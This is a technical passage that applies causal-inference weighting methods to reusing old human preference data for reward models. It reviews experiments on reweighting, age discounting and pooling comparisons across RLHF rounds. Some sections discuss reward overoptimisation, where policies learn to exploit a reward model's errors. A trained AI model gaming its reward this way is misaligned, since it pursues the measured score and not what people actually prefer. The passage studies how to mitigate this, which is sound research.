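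The analyst first removes patients whose propensities occur in only one treatment group. In the version that Li, Schuemie and colleagues (2026) tested in *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, the analyst then removes the patients whose propensities are most at odds with the treatment they received. The result is supposed to describe patients whose treatment the records explain reasonably well.

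This worry mostly doesn't apply to a preference log, because a language model samples an unlikely response by chance, not because of some fact about the prompt that the developer failed to record. The worry does apply if someone chose which responses to show to raters, or if another model wrote some of them. A record with an enormous weight may be labeled with the wrong model, so the developer should check the heaviest records before deciding what to do with them.

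### Overlap weights

In 2018, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky proposed a method that needs no cut-off. It weights each person by the probability of receiving the other treatment, which is $1-e$ for treated people and $e$ for untreated people, so no weight can exceed 1. Someone with a propensity of 0.01 who nevertheless got the drug has a weight of 0.99, whereas inverse probability weighting would give 100.

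The weighted data represent a population in which patients count in proportion to $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the propensity. This product is largest at $e = 0.5$ and falls towards zero as $e$ approaches 0 or 1, so the estimate mainly concerns patients who could have received either treatment.

Overlap weights have another attractive property. If the analyst estimates the propensities by ordinary logistic regression, the weighted averages of every covariate in the model are exactly equal in the two groups. The reason is short. With $A_i=1$ for treated people and 0 for the rest, and $x_i$ for a covariate, logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that

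$$\sum_i (A_i-\hat e_i)\,x_i=0$$

Since $A_i-\hat e_i$ equals $1-\hat e_i$ for treated people and $-\hat e_i$ for untreated people, the equation becomes

$$\sum_{\text{treated}}(1-\hat e_i)\,x_i=\sum_{\text{untreated}}\hat e_i\,x_i$$

The model's intercept also makes the total weights equal, so the averages match too. This guarantee covers only what is in the model. For example, two groups can have the same average age while one contains mostly the very young and the very old. The match is also only approximate when the regression penalises large coefficients, as it usually does with thousands of covariates.

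A logged comparison belongs to the old model's group, so its overlap weight is $e=w/(1+w)$. This is close to $w$ when $w$ is small and levels off at 1 when $w$ is large, much like capping $w$ at 1. In the length example, the short pairs get a weight of 0.092 each and the long pairs 0.989. Together the short pairs make up 90% of the total weight, and the linear reward model has a slope of about 1.85.

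| Method | Short pairs in the population it describes | Effective sample size | Slope of the linear reward model | Average loss on the target policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 10% | 12 | −1.8 | 0.40 |
| Cap of 10 | 50% | 40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Overlap weights | 90% | 560 | 1.85 | 1.74 |
| No weights | 99% | 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| Trimming above 10 | 100% | 990 | 3.0 | 2.63 |

The target policy would write short pairs only 10% of the time, so the overlap population has nearly the reverse of the mix of short and long pairs that the developer cares about. Overlap weights at least keep the long pairs in the log, and the reward model with the squared term still recovers the true preferences.

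### A test on 11 million patients

Li and colleagues compared these methods on the records of 11.4 million American patients starting treatment for high blood pressure. They used four databases and 12 comparisons between drugs or drug classes, and estimated propensities from about 12,000 patient characteristics. For each comparison, they looked at 160 negative controls, which are outcomes that neither treatment should affect. Any effect found on such an outcome is an error, and a sound method should produce a statistically significant one about 5% of the time. They tested nine methods, including both kinds of trimming (with a trimming fraction of 10%), overlap weights, matching and stratification, for a total of 69,120 estimates.

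Overlap weighting and trimming by Crump and colleagues' rule produced the fewest false positives. Trimming by Stürmer and colleagues' rule produced the most in all four databases. Li and colleagues think this rule removes too many of the patients who have counterparts in the other treatment group. In one comparison, 25% of the patients taking metoprolol had an irregular heartbeat, against 7% of those taking lisinopril. Stürmer trimming and weighting overcorrected the difference, giving 23% for metoprolol and 29% for lisinopril. Matching each metoprolol patient to one similar lisinopril patient gave 13% in both groups.

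The ranking in the same comparison was less clear on other measures. One-to-one matching had the lowest mean squared error. When the negative controls were used to recalibrate every method to a 5% false-positive rate, most of the differences shrank, and stratification missed fewer real effects than most other methods, though the Stürmer rule stayed last. Li and colleagues recommend Crump trimming or one-to-one matching as a default but say that no method is best everywhere.

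The test can't measure the error that comes from answering a question about a different population, which matters a great deal for reusing old data. A treatment that has no effect on an outcome has no effect on it in any population, so the correct answer stays the same when a method switches populations. The study's positive controls don't fix this, because Li and colleagues made them by shifting the estimates for the negative controls by a fixed amount. The results therefore show only which methods remove confounding well.

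Matching is supposed to describe the people who took the drug, but it can change the population considerably by excluding those who have no close match. A quarter of the metoprolol patients had an irregular heartbeat, compared with only 13% of the matched ones. The excluded patients tended to be sicker.

### Whether a different answer is good enough

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether texting patients a link to order a home test for sexually transmitted infections gets more of them tested than inviting them to walk in. The only trial enrolled no women, but most of the clinic's patients are women. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Transportability without positivity*, with data from a real trial after removing the women. Restricting the analysis to men gives a valid answer about men but no guidance on what to offer women. The clinic still has to offer them something,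 because "abstaining from a decision is a decision", as Zivich and colleagues write in a later paper, *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (2024).

In their simulation of the clinic, two thirds of the patients were women, and the home test raised the share tested by 21.7 percentage points. The estimate for men was 10.6 points too high when used for the whole clinic, and its 95% confidence interval contained the clinic's true figure in only 4% of the simulations.

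The usual reply is that a precise answer about some people can be more useful than a very imprecise one about everyone. Doctors are also divided over how to treat patients with propensities near 0.5, so evidence about these patients can settle real decisions. A simulation in *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (Orihara, Komukai and Li, 2026) partly supports this reply. The researchers simulated poor overlap and set the average effect in the full population at 0.75. With 2,000 people, the root mean squared error was 0.81 for inverse probability weighting and 0.38 for overlap weights, even though overlap weights estimate the effect in a different population and the researchers scored them against the full-population effect.

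However, nearly all of that 0.38 was bias, which was just as large with 2,000 people as with 500. The confidence intervals would also mislead anyone who took them to describe the full population, because they contained its true effect only 10.5% of the time with overlap weights and 12.8% with Crump trimming.

The reply is weaker still for a reward model. Researchers who trim their data can state that the result applies only to men, or only to stages II to IV, and doctors can be cautious with everyone else. But a reward model scores every response with no such caveat, including the kinds that trimming removed, and policy training then searches for responses with high scores. Changing the question only makes sense if the developer also restricts the policy to responses that the remaining log covers, for example with a strong KL penalty or the pessimistic methods from learning theory. That choice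 is coherent, but it gives up any improvements that come from the new model responding differently from earlier ones.

*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, recommends that researchers define the question and check the overlap before they apply a result to a new population. A developer who follows this order at least knows when a method has changed the question.

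### Balancing a few features instead of the whole text

One way to keep the original question is to ask less of the weights. Thelen, Miano and Keele (2025), in *A primer on using balancing weights to estimate inverse probability weights*, recommend choosing weights directly, without a propensity model, so as to minimise

$$\text{imbalance}+\lambda\times\text{spread of the weights}$$

Imbalance is the remaining difference between the groups on a list of covariates, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it the analyst will tolerate in exchange for more even weights. In an example with 5,431 hospital patients, weights from a logistic regression removed 81% of the imbalance and left an effective sample size of 4,992. Balancing weights removed more than 99% and left 5,020.

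Overlap was weak in parts of that example, but even the logistic regression's weights left an effective sample size close to the full number of patients. No choice of weights can make up for missing records. In the length example, matching the new model's mix of lengths still leaves an effective sample size of 12.

With real responses, a developer could weight the log so that its average length, tone, topic and number of refusals match those of the new model's responses. These weights might be far more even than density ratios, which change with every difference in wording. This approach assumes that the matched features include every feature that affects people's preferences and that the reward model gets wrong. That assumption is close to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's latent positivity.

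### Extrapolating from the stable estimates

Orihara and colleagues start from overlap weights and extrapolate to the full population. They weight people in proportion to $\{e(1-e)\}^\beta$, which gives the overlap population at $\beta=1$ and counts everyone equally at $\beta=0$. Estimates are stable near $\beta=1$ but not near 0, so the method computes them at 50 values of $\beta$, the largest 0.99 and the smallest well above 0. It then fits a polynomial to these estimates and takes its value at $\beta=0$.

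The polynomial has to describe the curve correctly where there are no estimates to check it. In the simulation with 2,000 people, the extrapolation worked fairly well. The bias fell to 0.09, and the confidence intervals contained the true effect 92.2% of the time. The root mean squared error was 0.44, still a little higher than with overlap weights. Adding an outcome model helped more. The error was 0.30 for an ordinary doubly robust estimate and 0.24 for a doubly robust version of the extrapolation. When the researchers left an important covariate out of the outcome model, these errors rose only to 0.37 and 0.26.

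In a real dataset on smoking and lung capacity in 439 young people, of whom 65 smoked, the extrapolated effect depended on the curve used. A straight line put the effect of smoking at −0.08 litres, and polynomials of degree two, three and four put it at −0.13, −0.18 and −0.20. Inverse probability weighting gave −0.18. All of these estimates had confidence intervals that included zero.

The length example shows the same problem more clearly. To target the new model's pairs, the weights can be the density ratio multiplied by $(1-e)^\beta$, which again gives overlap weights at $\beta=1$. The longer response's estimated win rate is then 86% at $\beta=1$, 73% at 0.75 and 50% at 0.5. A straight line fitted to these points reaches 15.6% at $\beta=0$, close to the true 13.8%. A quadratic curve passes through all three points exactly but reaches −23%, which is impossible. One cannot tell from the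 three estimates that the line gives the better answer, even though it fits them less closely.

### Putting limits on the error

In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) split the average effect into a part from people with good overlap and a part from everyone else. They compute an ordinary confidence interval for the first part. They bound the second part instead of estimating it, by assuming a limit, $L$, on how fast outcomes can change as people's characteristics change and computing the widest range of effects compatible with that limit. Since nobody knows the right $L$, the analyst raises it step by step to see how irregular the outcomes would have to be before the conclusion fails. How quickly outcomes vary among people with good overlap suggests which values of $L$ are plausible.

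One test of this approach used data on 539 people from an experiment that paid unemployed workers a bonus for finding a job. Because the treatment was random, the true effect was known, and the researchers could create poor overlap by selecting which records to use. As overlap got worse, the interval from the trimmed data missed the true effect increasingly often. The researchers had chosen the cut-off that gave the shortest interval, a common practice that favours estimates that look more certain than they are. The worst-case range did contain the effect among the removed people, but it was wide.

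In the length example, suppose the long pairs are gone and the developer wants to know how often people would choose the longer response among the new model's pairs. With no assumption, the figure could be anything from 9.5% to 99.5%, because long pairs make up 90% of the total and people might choose the longer response in none or all of them. Suppose instead that the log-odds of choosing the longer response change by at most $L$ for each extra unit of length. The short pairs have log-odds of 3, and the long pairs are three units away. With $L=1$, the range is 55% to 99%, which wrongly suggests that people prefer longer answers. The range doesn't include the true figure until $L=2$, when it is 13.8% to 99.5%. The developer can't use the remaining log to choose between these values of $L$, because it contains only short pairs.

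This range is too wide to use for training a reward model. But a developer can see from it that the old log isn't enough to determine whether the new model's answers are too long, which is more useful than a slope of 3.0 with a small standard error.

### Bringing in outside information

Zivich and colleagues accept that some of the answer has to come from outside the data. Their synthesis method fits an ordinary statistical model where the trial has participants. Where it has none, a simulation model based on other studies or expert judgement adjusts the predictions. The analyst sets a range of plausible values for the adjustments, draws from it thousands of times and reports the spread of results.

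Zivich and colleagues argue that this assumes less than it seems to. Anyone who applies the result for men to the whole clinic is also modeling women, by assuming with certainty that the adjustment for them is exactly zero. In their simulation, synthesis with accurate outside information had almost no bias, and 98% of its intervals contained the true value. When the outside information had the wrong sign, the estimate was 20.5 points too high and none of the intervals contained the true value. When the analyst allowed a wide range around zero to reflect how little they knew, all the intervals contained the true value, but they were nearly four times as wide as those from the restricted analysis.

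Their later simulation closely resembles the length example. A trial of HIV treatment includes only people with CD4 counts up to 300, while the target population includes people with much higher counts. Within the trial, the benefit of treatment rises steadily with the count. In one scenario, it stops rising above 300. A statistical model that extends the trend then overestimates the average benefit by 22%, and only 7% of its confidence intervals contain the truth. That figure is 0% for restricting the population and about 95% for synthesis. When the trend does continue above 300, extrapolation also reaches 95%, but the trial data look much the same in both scenarios.

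Zivich and colleagues also applied the method to real data, comparing two HIV drugs with one. The trial covered women with CD4 counts from 124 to 771 cells per cubic millimetre, and 29% of the women in the target population fell outside that range. They judged from early drug studies that the second drug would at worst lower the count by 20 in those women and at best raise it by 100 or 150, depending on whether they were above or below the range. That put the average benefit for the whole population between 50 and 94. Plain extrapolation gave 51, with a confidence interval from −47 to 150.

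### New comparisons where the old log has none

For preference data, synthesis suggests using the old log where it overlaps with the new model's responses and collecting new comparisons where it doesn't. This is an inference from epidemiological work that did not involve reward models. But developers are in a better position than most epidemiologists, who can't reopen a finished trial to admit women. In the simulations by Zivich and colleagues, the accurate outside information came from a second, simulated trial in the target population. A developer can get the equivalent by paying for new comparisons of the new model's responses.

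The old log saves more when it covers more of the new model's output. In the length example, if the developer buys 100 new comparisons, all between long responses, and weights the two kinds of pair to match the target policy, the effective sample size rises from 12 to 136. Discarding the old log and buying 100 comparisons of the new model's ordinary output would give an effective sample size of 100. The old log adds little here because only a tenth of the new model's pairs are short.

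If the new model wrote short pairs 90% of the time instead, the same 100 long comparisons would raise the effective sample size from 550 to 1,100, while starting afresh would still give only 100.

The developer has to decide what counts as covered by the old data. Token probabilities are too strict a test, since they would class most long responses as new. It is more practical to group responses by features such as length, topic and caution. Checking the old reward model's accuracy on a few fresh pairs from each group can then show where new labels would help most.

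Splitting the work this way means that current raters judge the long pairs and earlier raters the short ones, so a change in guidelines between rounds would look like a preference about length. Some of the new budget therefore has to go toward having current raters judge short pairs again.

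## Experiments that reweight old preference data

Researchers have reweighted old comparisons for language models in only a few experiments, most of which used simulated judges. The reweighted methods usually beat the standard ones. But in the most thorough test of density ratios, the researchers flattened the weights until they were almost equal, so the weights may explain little of the gain. Weighting by age has clearer support, though only in logs where researchers introduced the preference changes.

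### Retraining the reward model on the same log

Ackermann and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model to write 278,496 pairs of responses. A large public reward model, standing in for human judges, picked the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a smaller reward model on these choices and used it to train the policy on 100,000 sampled responses. They then computed density ratios for the original pairs, retrained the reward model with weights based on those ratios, and continued training the policy. The two-stage version retrains the reward model once, and the three-stage version retrains it twice. Neither version adds responses or choices to the preference data.

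At each retraining, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and reset the optimiser and the value function, a network that PPO uses to predict rewards.

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table shows how often each trained model beat the dataset's reference response, according to the same large reward model that had labelled the log. WPO is a weighted form of DPO.

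| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | Three-stage correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

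The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the correction. The other rows are single runs, and the 6.9B model used GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO. Another baseline sampled new responses from the current policy and labelled them automatically, and it averaged 57.1% on the first task. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the large reward model as judge, the correction still scored higher than PPO, at 70.4% to 57.0%. The correction took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for PPO.

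The simulated judge always chose the response it scored higher, so the log had none of the noisy labels or preference drift found in real logs.

### What the weights contributed

Raw density ratios would have been far too uneven, so Ackermann and colleagues changed them in two ways:

$$\tilde w_i=\left(\frac{\rho_i}{0.9+0.1\,\rho_i}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction is a relative weight. It compares the new policy with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new policy, so it can never exceed 10. (With an even mixture, it would be twice the overlap weight.) The exponent then moves the weights close to 1. A pair that the new policy is a million times more likely to write than the old policy gets a weight of 1.002, and a pair that it is a million times less likely to write gets 0.986. These weights differ by less than 2%, although the density ratios differ by a factor of a trillion.

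In the length example, these weights would leave the linear reward model's slope at 2.8, whereas the full weights move it to −1.8. Ackermann and colleagues suggest choosing an exponent that roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. For their 106-token chat responses, that would be about 0.009, so an exponent of 0.001 makes the weights much flatter than even this guideline would.

They also tried larger exponents on summarisation, without the mixture. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, a ratio of a million becomes a weight of 1.5, which is no longer negligible, but the win rate was no higher than at 0.001. Larger weights also add noise, so this doesn't prove that the correction is useless, but the gain shows no sign of growing with the exponent.

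The ablation, in which the researchers made only some of the changes, supports the same conclusion. They ran each version once.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Two-stage correction | 68.6% |
| Three-stage correction | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the three-stage version. The two-stage version adds only 1.1 points to that, which is less than the usual difference between runs. Simply weakening PPO's penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

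The remaining gain could come from the weights or from replacing the reward model. A second reward model trained on the same pairs would probably make slightly different errors, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would lose that advantage. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include that version.

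Better evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in which the policy chooses two numbers instead of writing text. This experiment used unflattened ratios and a reward model with only four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward. Standard PPO stalled, while the corrected version came close to the best possible policy in three stages. This fits the theory, but a two-dimensional problem doesn't have the poor overlap found with long texts.

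Ackermann and colleagues note that their method needs the probability that the original model assigned to each logged response, and they leave data from additional policies to future work. All their pairs came from the model that policy training started from. In principle, a developer could compute the weights for each batch by dividing by the probabilities from the model that generated it, but this experiment doesn't test that on a log built up over several generations of models.

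### Weighting DPO by the current policy's probabilities

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) weights each logged pair of responses in the DPO loss by the pair's probability under the current policy, so it doesn't need the logging probabilities. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) justify this weight with a thought experiment. If we sampled pairs from the current policy forever and kept only those in the log, along with the recorded choice, each logged pair would appear in proportion to its probability under that policy.

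The thought experiment assumes that the log contains every possible pair exactly once. A real log contains more of the kinds of pairs that the old model tended to write. WPO does not adjust for this excess, so Ackermann and colleagues object that it is a proper correction only if the old policy was uniform.

The probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously, so Zhou and colleagues average over its $T$ tokens:

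$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that point. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the denominator is also 0.5, so either one counts as 1. Without this adjustment, a response would lose weight merely because the prompt allowed many good answers. Averaging over the response's tokens flattens the weights much as a small exponent does. If one 200-token response is a million times more likely than another and the denominators are the same, its weight is only 7% higher.

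Zhou and colleagues trained models on about 63,000 pairs of responses written by other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. An automated judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rates were adjusted for length. WPO raised the win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral 7B model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. These are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. Without WPO's denominator adjustment, the Mistral model's win rate was 22.0%, so more than half of its gain depended on that adjustment.

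Another test in the WPO paper based the weights on only one response in each pair. Using the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full weights, while using the chosen response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. These results are hard to explain as a correction for distribution shift, which needs the probabilities of both responses. WPO may therefore help mainly because it does less to lower the probability of responses that the policy would hardly ever write anyway.

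The gains are also uneven. When Zhou and colleagues included the model's own responses in the training data, Llama 3 scored 66.7% on a set of grade-school maths problems after WPO and 75.1% after DPO. In Ackermann and colleagues' results, WPO did better than DPO in three of six settings and worse in the other three, although they describe its improvement over DPO as consistent.

### Putting the old model back in the denominator

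Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, weight each pair's DPO loss by the full density ratio, with the reference model in the denominator. They cap the ratio to limit the variance. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the ratio and the limit, which would make the limit a minimum, but the text describes a maximum.)

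Their purpose is to stop the policy drifting too far during a single training run. DPO has no explicit KL penalty while it trains. Its loss does contain a term that grows with the square of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

and pulls the policy back towards the reference. This term pulls in the same direction as a KL penalty if the current policy wrote the pairs, but not if they come from an older policy. The density ratio restores the match, provided there is no cap and both models can write the same responses. In an example with four possible responses, the weighted term agreed closely with the KL penalty at every strength of regularisation. The unweighted term agreed less and less as regularisation weakened, and eventually could pull the opposite way.

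The weights also slow learning. They start at 1 because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. If training makes the chosen response twice as likely and the rejected one a hundredth as likely, the pair's weight falls to 0.02 and it almost stops affecting the policy. Nguyen and colleagues report less overoptimisation than with DPO and other regularised methods, especially when the regularisation was weak. This reduction is useful on a fixed log, but it comes partly from learning less from each pair as training goes on.

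Their formula assumes that the reference model wrote the log, which is not true of batches from earlier rounds.

Among related methods, *SIPO* (2025) applies clipped importance weights to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *InCo-DPO* (2025) combines responses from the current policy and from other sources into new preference data, and reports better results than with either kind of response alone.

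Similar ratios appear in research on stale rollouts, which are responses that a slightly older version of a model wrote during reinforcement learning. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) trained models on responses at least 256 updates old and matched the results of training on fresh ones by excluding far fewer tokens with extreme ratios than the standard method does. Removing the limits on ratios worked well at first, but then training collapsed. These ratios correct the update to the policy, and a machine scores the responses. A correct answer to a maths problem stays correct however old it is, and a new one is easy to score, so the results don't settle whether old human judgements are worth keeping.

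### Discounting comparisons by age

*Right Now, Wrong Then* limits the effect of preference drift with a version of DPO that multiplies the loss of a record from time $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present. Most of the paper's language-model experiments used $\gamma=0.95$ and 100 time steps. With these settings, a record's weight halves about every 14 steps, and 10,000 records spread evenly over the period have an effective sample size of about 3,850.

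The paper proves a limit on how much reward the trained policy can lose, for a simple class of policies. The proof assumes that the reference model's responses cover all the relevant features, that every time step has some data, and that the total drift in the preference parameters has a known limit $B_T$. The error then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as many records. Methods for unchanging preferences can achieve $n^{-1/2}$, which takes four times as many.

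The discount that gives this result is

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. In the paper's synthetic test, eight parameters drift by a total of about 3.1 over 100 steps, so the formula gives 0.94. The exact value mattered little there. Final accuracy was about the same for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.9, though smaller values needed more training. Keeping only the newest 33 steps, the best window for that test, eventually worked about as well as discounting.

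For the tests with Llama 2 7B, the researchers created the drift themselves:

- They moved survey answers gradually from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted version predicted over 60% of current preferences correctly, and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt made no real difference.
- They labelled older pairs with one reward model and newer pairs with another. If the switch came late and most labels changed, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 points. It cost nothing when the labels didn't change.
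- They shifted the labels gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. Discounting improved accuracy by more than 10 points.

In the last dataset, the researchers set $\gamma$ using the time of the change, which a developer might not know. In the two experiments with reward-model labels, they assigned dates to pairs at random, so older and newer records contained the same kinds of response. In a real log, the oldest records come from the oldest model, so discounting old records can remove the only evidence about some kinds of response along with the outdated choices.

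An age discount also only partly corrects the error caused by a sudden change in preferences. In the length example, suppose the ideal length falls from 3 to 2 just before the newest of three equal batches is collected, and every pair compares these two lengths. People now prefer length 3 only 27% of the time. Pooling the batches gives an estimate of 58%. Discounting with $\gamma=0.5$ lowers it to 47%, which correctly favors length 2 but is still 20 percentage points too high. Using only the newest batch gives the correct 27%.

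*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) provides evidence that real people's preferences drift enough to matter. Models trained on participants' answers made significantly more errors for participants whose responses or underlying preferences were unstable. The researchers also trained a model on each participant's answers from one session and tested it on answers from later sessions. For participants with changing preferences, performance got worse over time in three of four settings.

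### Estimating a new model's quality from old rankings

A developer might use an old log to evaluate a new model instead of training it. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies a log in which an old model listed $K$ responses to each prompt and a person ranked them. The goal is to estimate how often people would like the new model's first response best among the responses it lists.

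The experiments compare several estimators. The direct method uses a reward model and is correct if that model is correct. Inverse propensity weighting uses the density ratio of the whole ordered list and needs correct probabilities for both models. A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods.

Their improvement is to weight the set of responses $S$ instead of the ordered list, because a person's favourite shouldn't depend on the order:

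$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\nu_{\text{new}}(S_i\mid x_i)}{\nu_{\text{log}}(S_i\mid x_i)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i^*\mid x_i)}{\sum_{a\in S_i}\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x_i)}$$

Here $\nu$ is the probability of producing the set and $a_i^*$ is the person's favourite. If the new model gives the favourite a probability of 0.3 and the only other response 0.1, the second factor is 0.75. The estimator therefore gives partial credit, which is less noisy than counting a match or a mismatch. The gain is largest if people rank every candidate. Seven responses have 5,040 possible orders but form only one set, so the first factor is 1.

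In synthetic tests with seven possible responses per prompt, the doubly robust estimator for sets was the most accurate when the reward model had the right form. When the reward model was wrong enough, the direct method became less accurate than weighting, while the doubly robust estimators were affected less. Bhargava and colleagues then used 500 real prompts with seven responses each, treating the small model Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluating mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. Weighting by sets was the most accurate method for lists of more than two responses, and weighting by ordered lists was the least accurate at every list length.

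These results depend on having a small set of possible responses. With seven candidates, the density ratios stay manageable and the model's top choice has a good chance of coming first. In open-ended text, two independent samples from the same model are interchangeable, so the first beats the second half the time regardless of the model's quality. To find out whether a new model beats the old one, a developer has to estimate a different quantity, such as the new model's win rate against the old model's responses, and then has to deal with the full density ratio for long texts.

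### Adapting the reward model instead of the weights

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) combines the old comparisons with unlabelled responses from the new model. Its method, DIAL, trains a reward model on the old comparisons while training a critic to distinguish old responses from new ones using the reward model's internal features. The reward model is also trained to produce features that make this difficult. This is meant to help what it learned about old responses carry over to new ones.

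The critic measures the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike a density ratio, this distance stays finite and informative when the two distributions don't overlap.

One of their tests follows a policy as it changes during RLHF. They trained a Gemma 2B model on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse, including harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 rounds of PPO, they sampled the policy's responses and adapted the reward model to them without new labels. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate evaluation. They also reduced the learning rate during the adapted runs, but report that doing the same for the baseline didn't help. The test covers how a policy changes within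 a single run, which is usually less than models change over several generations.

Matching features can go wrong, because unlabelled responses don't show which old response a new one should resemble. Suppose the log in the length example has only pairs of lengths 1 and 2, and the new model writes only lengths 4 and 5. The reward model could treat 4 like 1 and 5 like 2, or 4 like 2 and 5 like 1. Either choice fits the old comparisons and leaves the critic unable to distinguish old features from new ones, but the first makes the reward model wrongly prefer 5 to 4. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of shortcut and suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

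New labels are still much more informative than old ones when the old and new texts differ a lot. In another test, Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on ratings of short fragments of student essays and used them to predict the ratings of whole essays. DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, while a reward model trained on labelled whole essays reached 0.86.

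## Experiments that keep, mix or discard old preference data

A developer who does not down-weight old comparisons must still decide whether to keep all, some or none of them. Keeping all of them worked best in the closest test of this choice, which used batches from successive versions of the same model. Most other experiments mix a model's own responses with those of unrelated models, which are often better. Responses in an old log are usually worse than the current model's, so these results only partly apply.

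### Keeping every batch or only the newest

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF with small models: a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Each round added 1,000 comparisons and ended with 6,000 steps of PPO against a newly trained reward model. The researchers compared three rules for choosing the reward model's training data:

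- The newest batch only, which is always 1,000 comparisons.
- All batches pooled, which makes 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round.
- A sample drawn equally from every batch, with the total held at 1,000. By the fourth round, about 750 of these are old.

They ran the newest-only rule with four random seeds and the other two with eight.

The results are curves that plot the large model's score of the policy against the policy's KL divergence from the original model, which grows as PPO training continues. In the first round the score rose, then collapsed, and was negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round none of the three rules led to such a collapse. Pooling gave the highest scores, mainly between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest batch. Wolf and colleagues call the advantage of pooling dramatic in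 their summary of the findings, but in their detailed account they write only that the other two rules "do not quite match" it.

### How much the age of the data mattered

Pooling added up to 3,000 older comparisons to the whole newest batch, so the old data clearly helped, but a reward model usually improves with more data of any kind. The sampling rule is a better test of whether age matters, because it replaced three quarters of the newest batch with older comparisons and the policy did no worse. Sampling's small advantage could easily be chance, since the condition it was compared with had only four seeds. The safest reading is that an old comparison was worth about as much as a new one in this experiment.

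A fourth rule, using 4,000 comparisons, all between responses from the latest policy, would have measured the harm from older data at a larger scale. Coverage theory suggests that this rule would beat pooling, but it would require four times as many new labels per round.

Two features of the experiment favour old data. The same large model judged every batch, so preferences could not drift. In this comparison, the researchers also restarted the policy from the original model in every round. At the start of each PPO run, the policy therefore wrote almost exactly the kind of response found in the first batch, and it moved away only as training went on. The first batch was still useful because the new reward model had to score responses like these.

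A developer who continues from the latest policy may never need to score such responses again. Wolf and colleagues didn't compare the three rules for a policy trained this way. When they continued from the latest policy using sampled data, it overoptimised early and could not recover. Its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

### Averaging old reward models instead of pooling the data

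Each round also produces a reward model, and a developer might combine these models instead of retraining on a growing log of preference data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, averaging their parameters, and using the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone, and neither kind of averaging matched pooling the data. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to pooling by the fourth round.

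The length example shows one way averaging can fail. Suppose the first batch contains only pairs of lengths 1 and 2, and the second only pairs of lengths 4 and 5. A linear reward model trained on the first batch has a slope of 3, and one trained on the second has a slope of −3. Their average has a slope of 0, so it scores all lengths equally. Adding a squared term to each model doesn't fix this, because neither batch alone contains evidence that the preference reverses. One model with a squared term, trained on both batches together, recovers the true reward.

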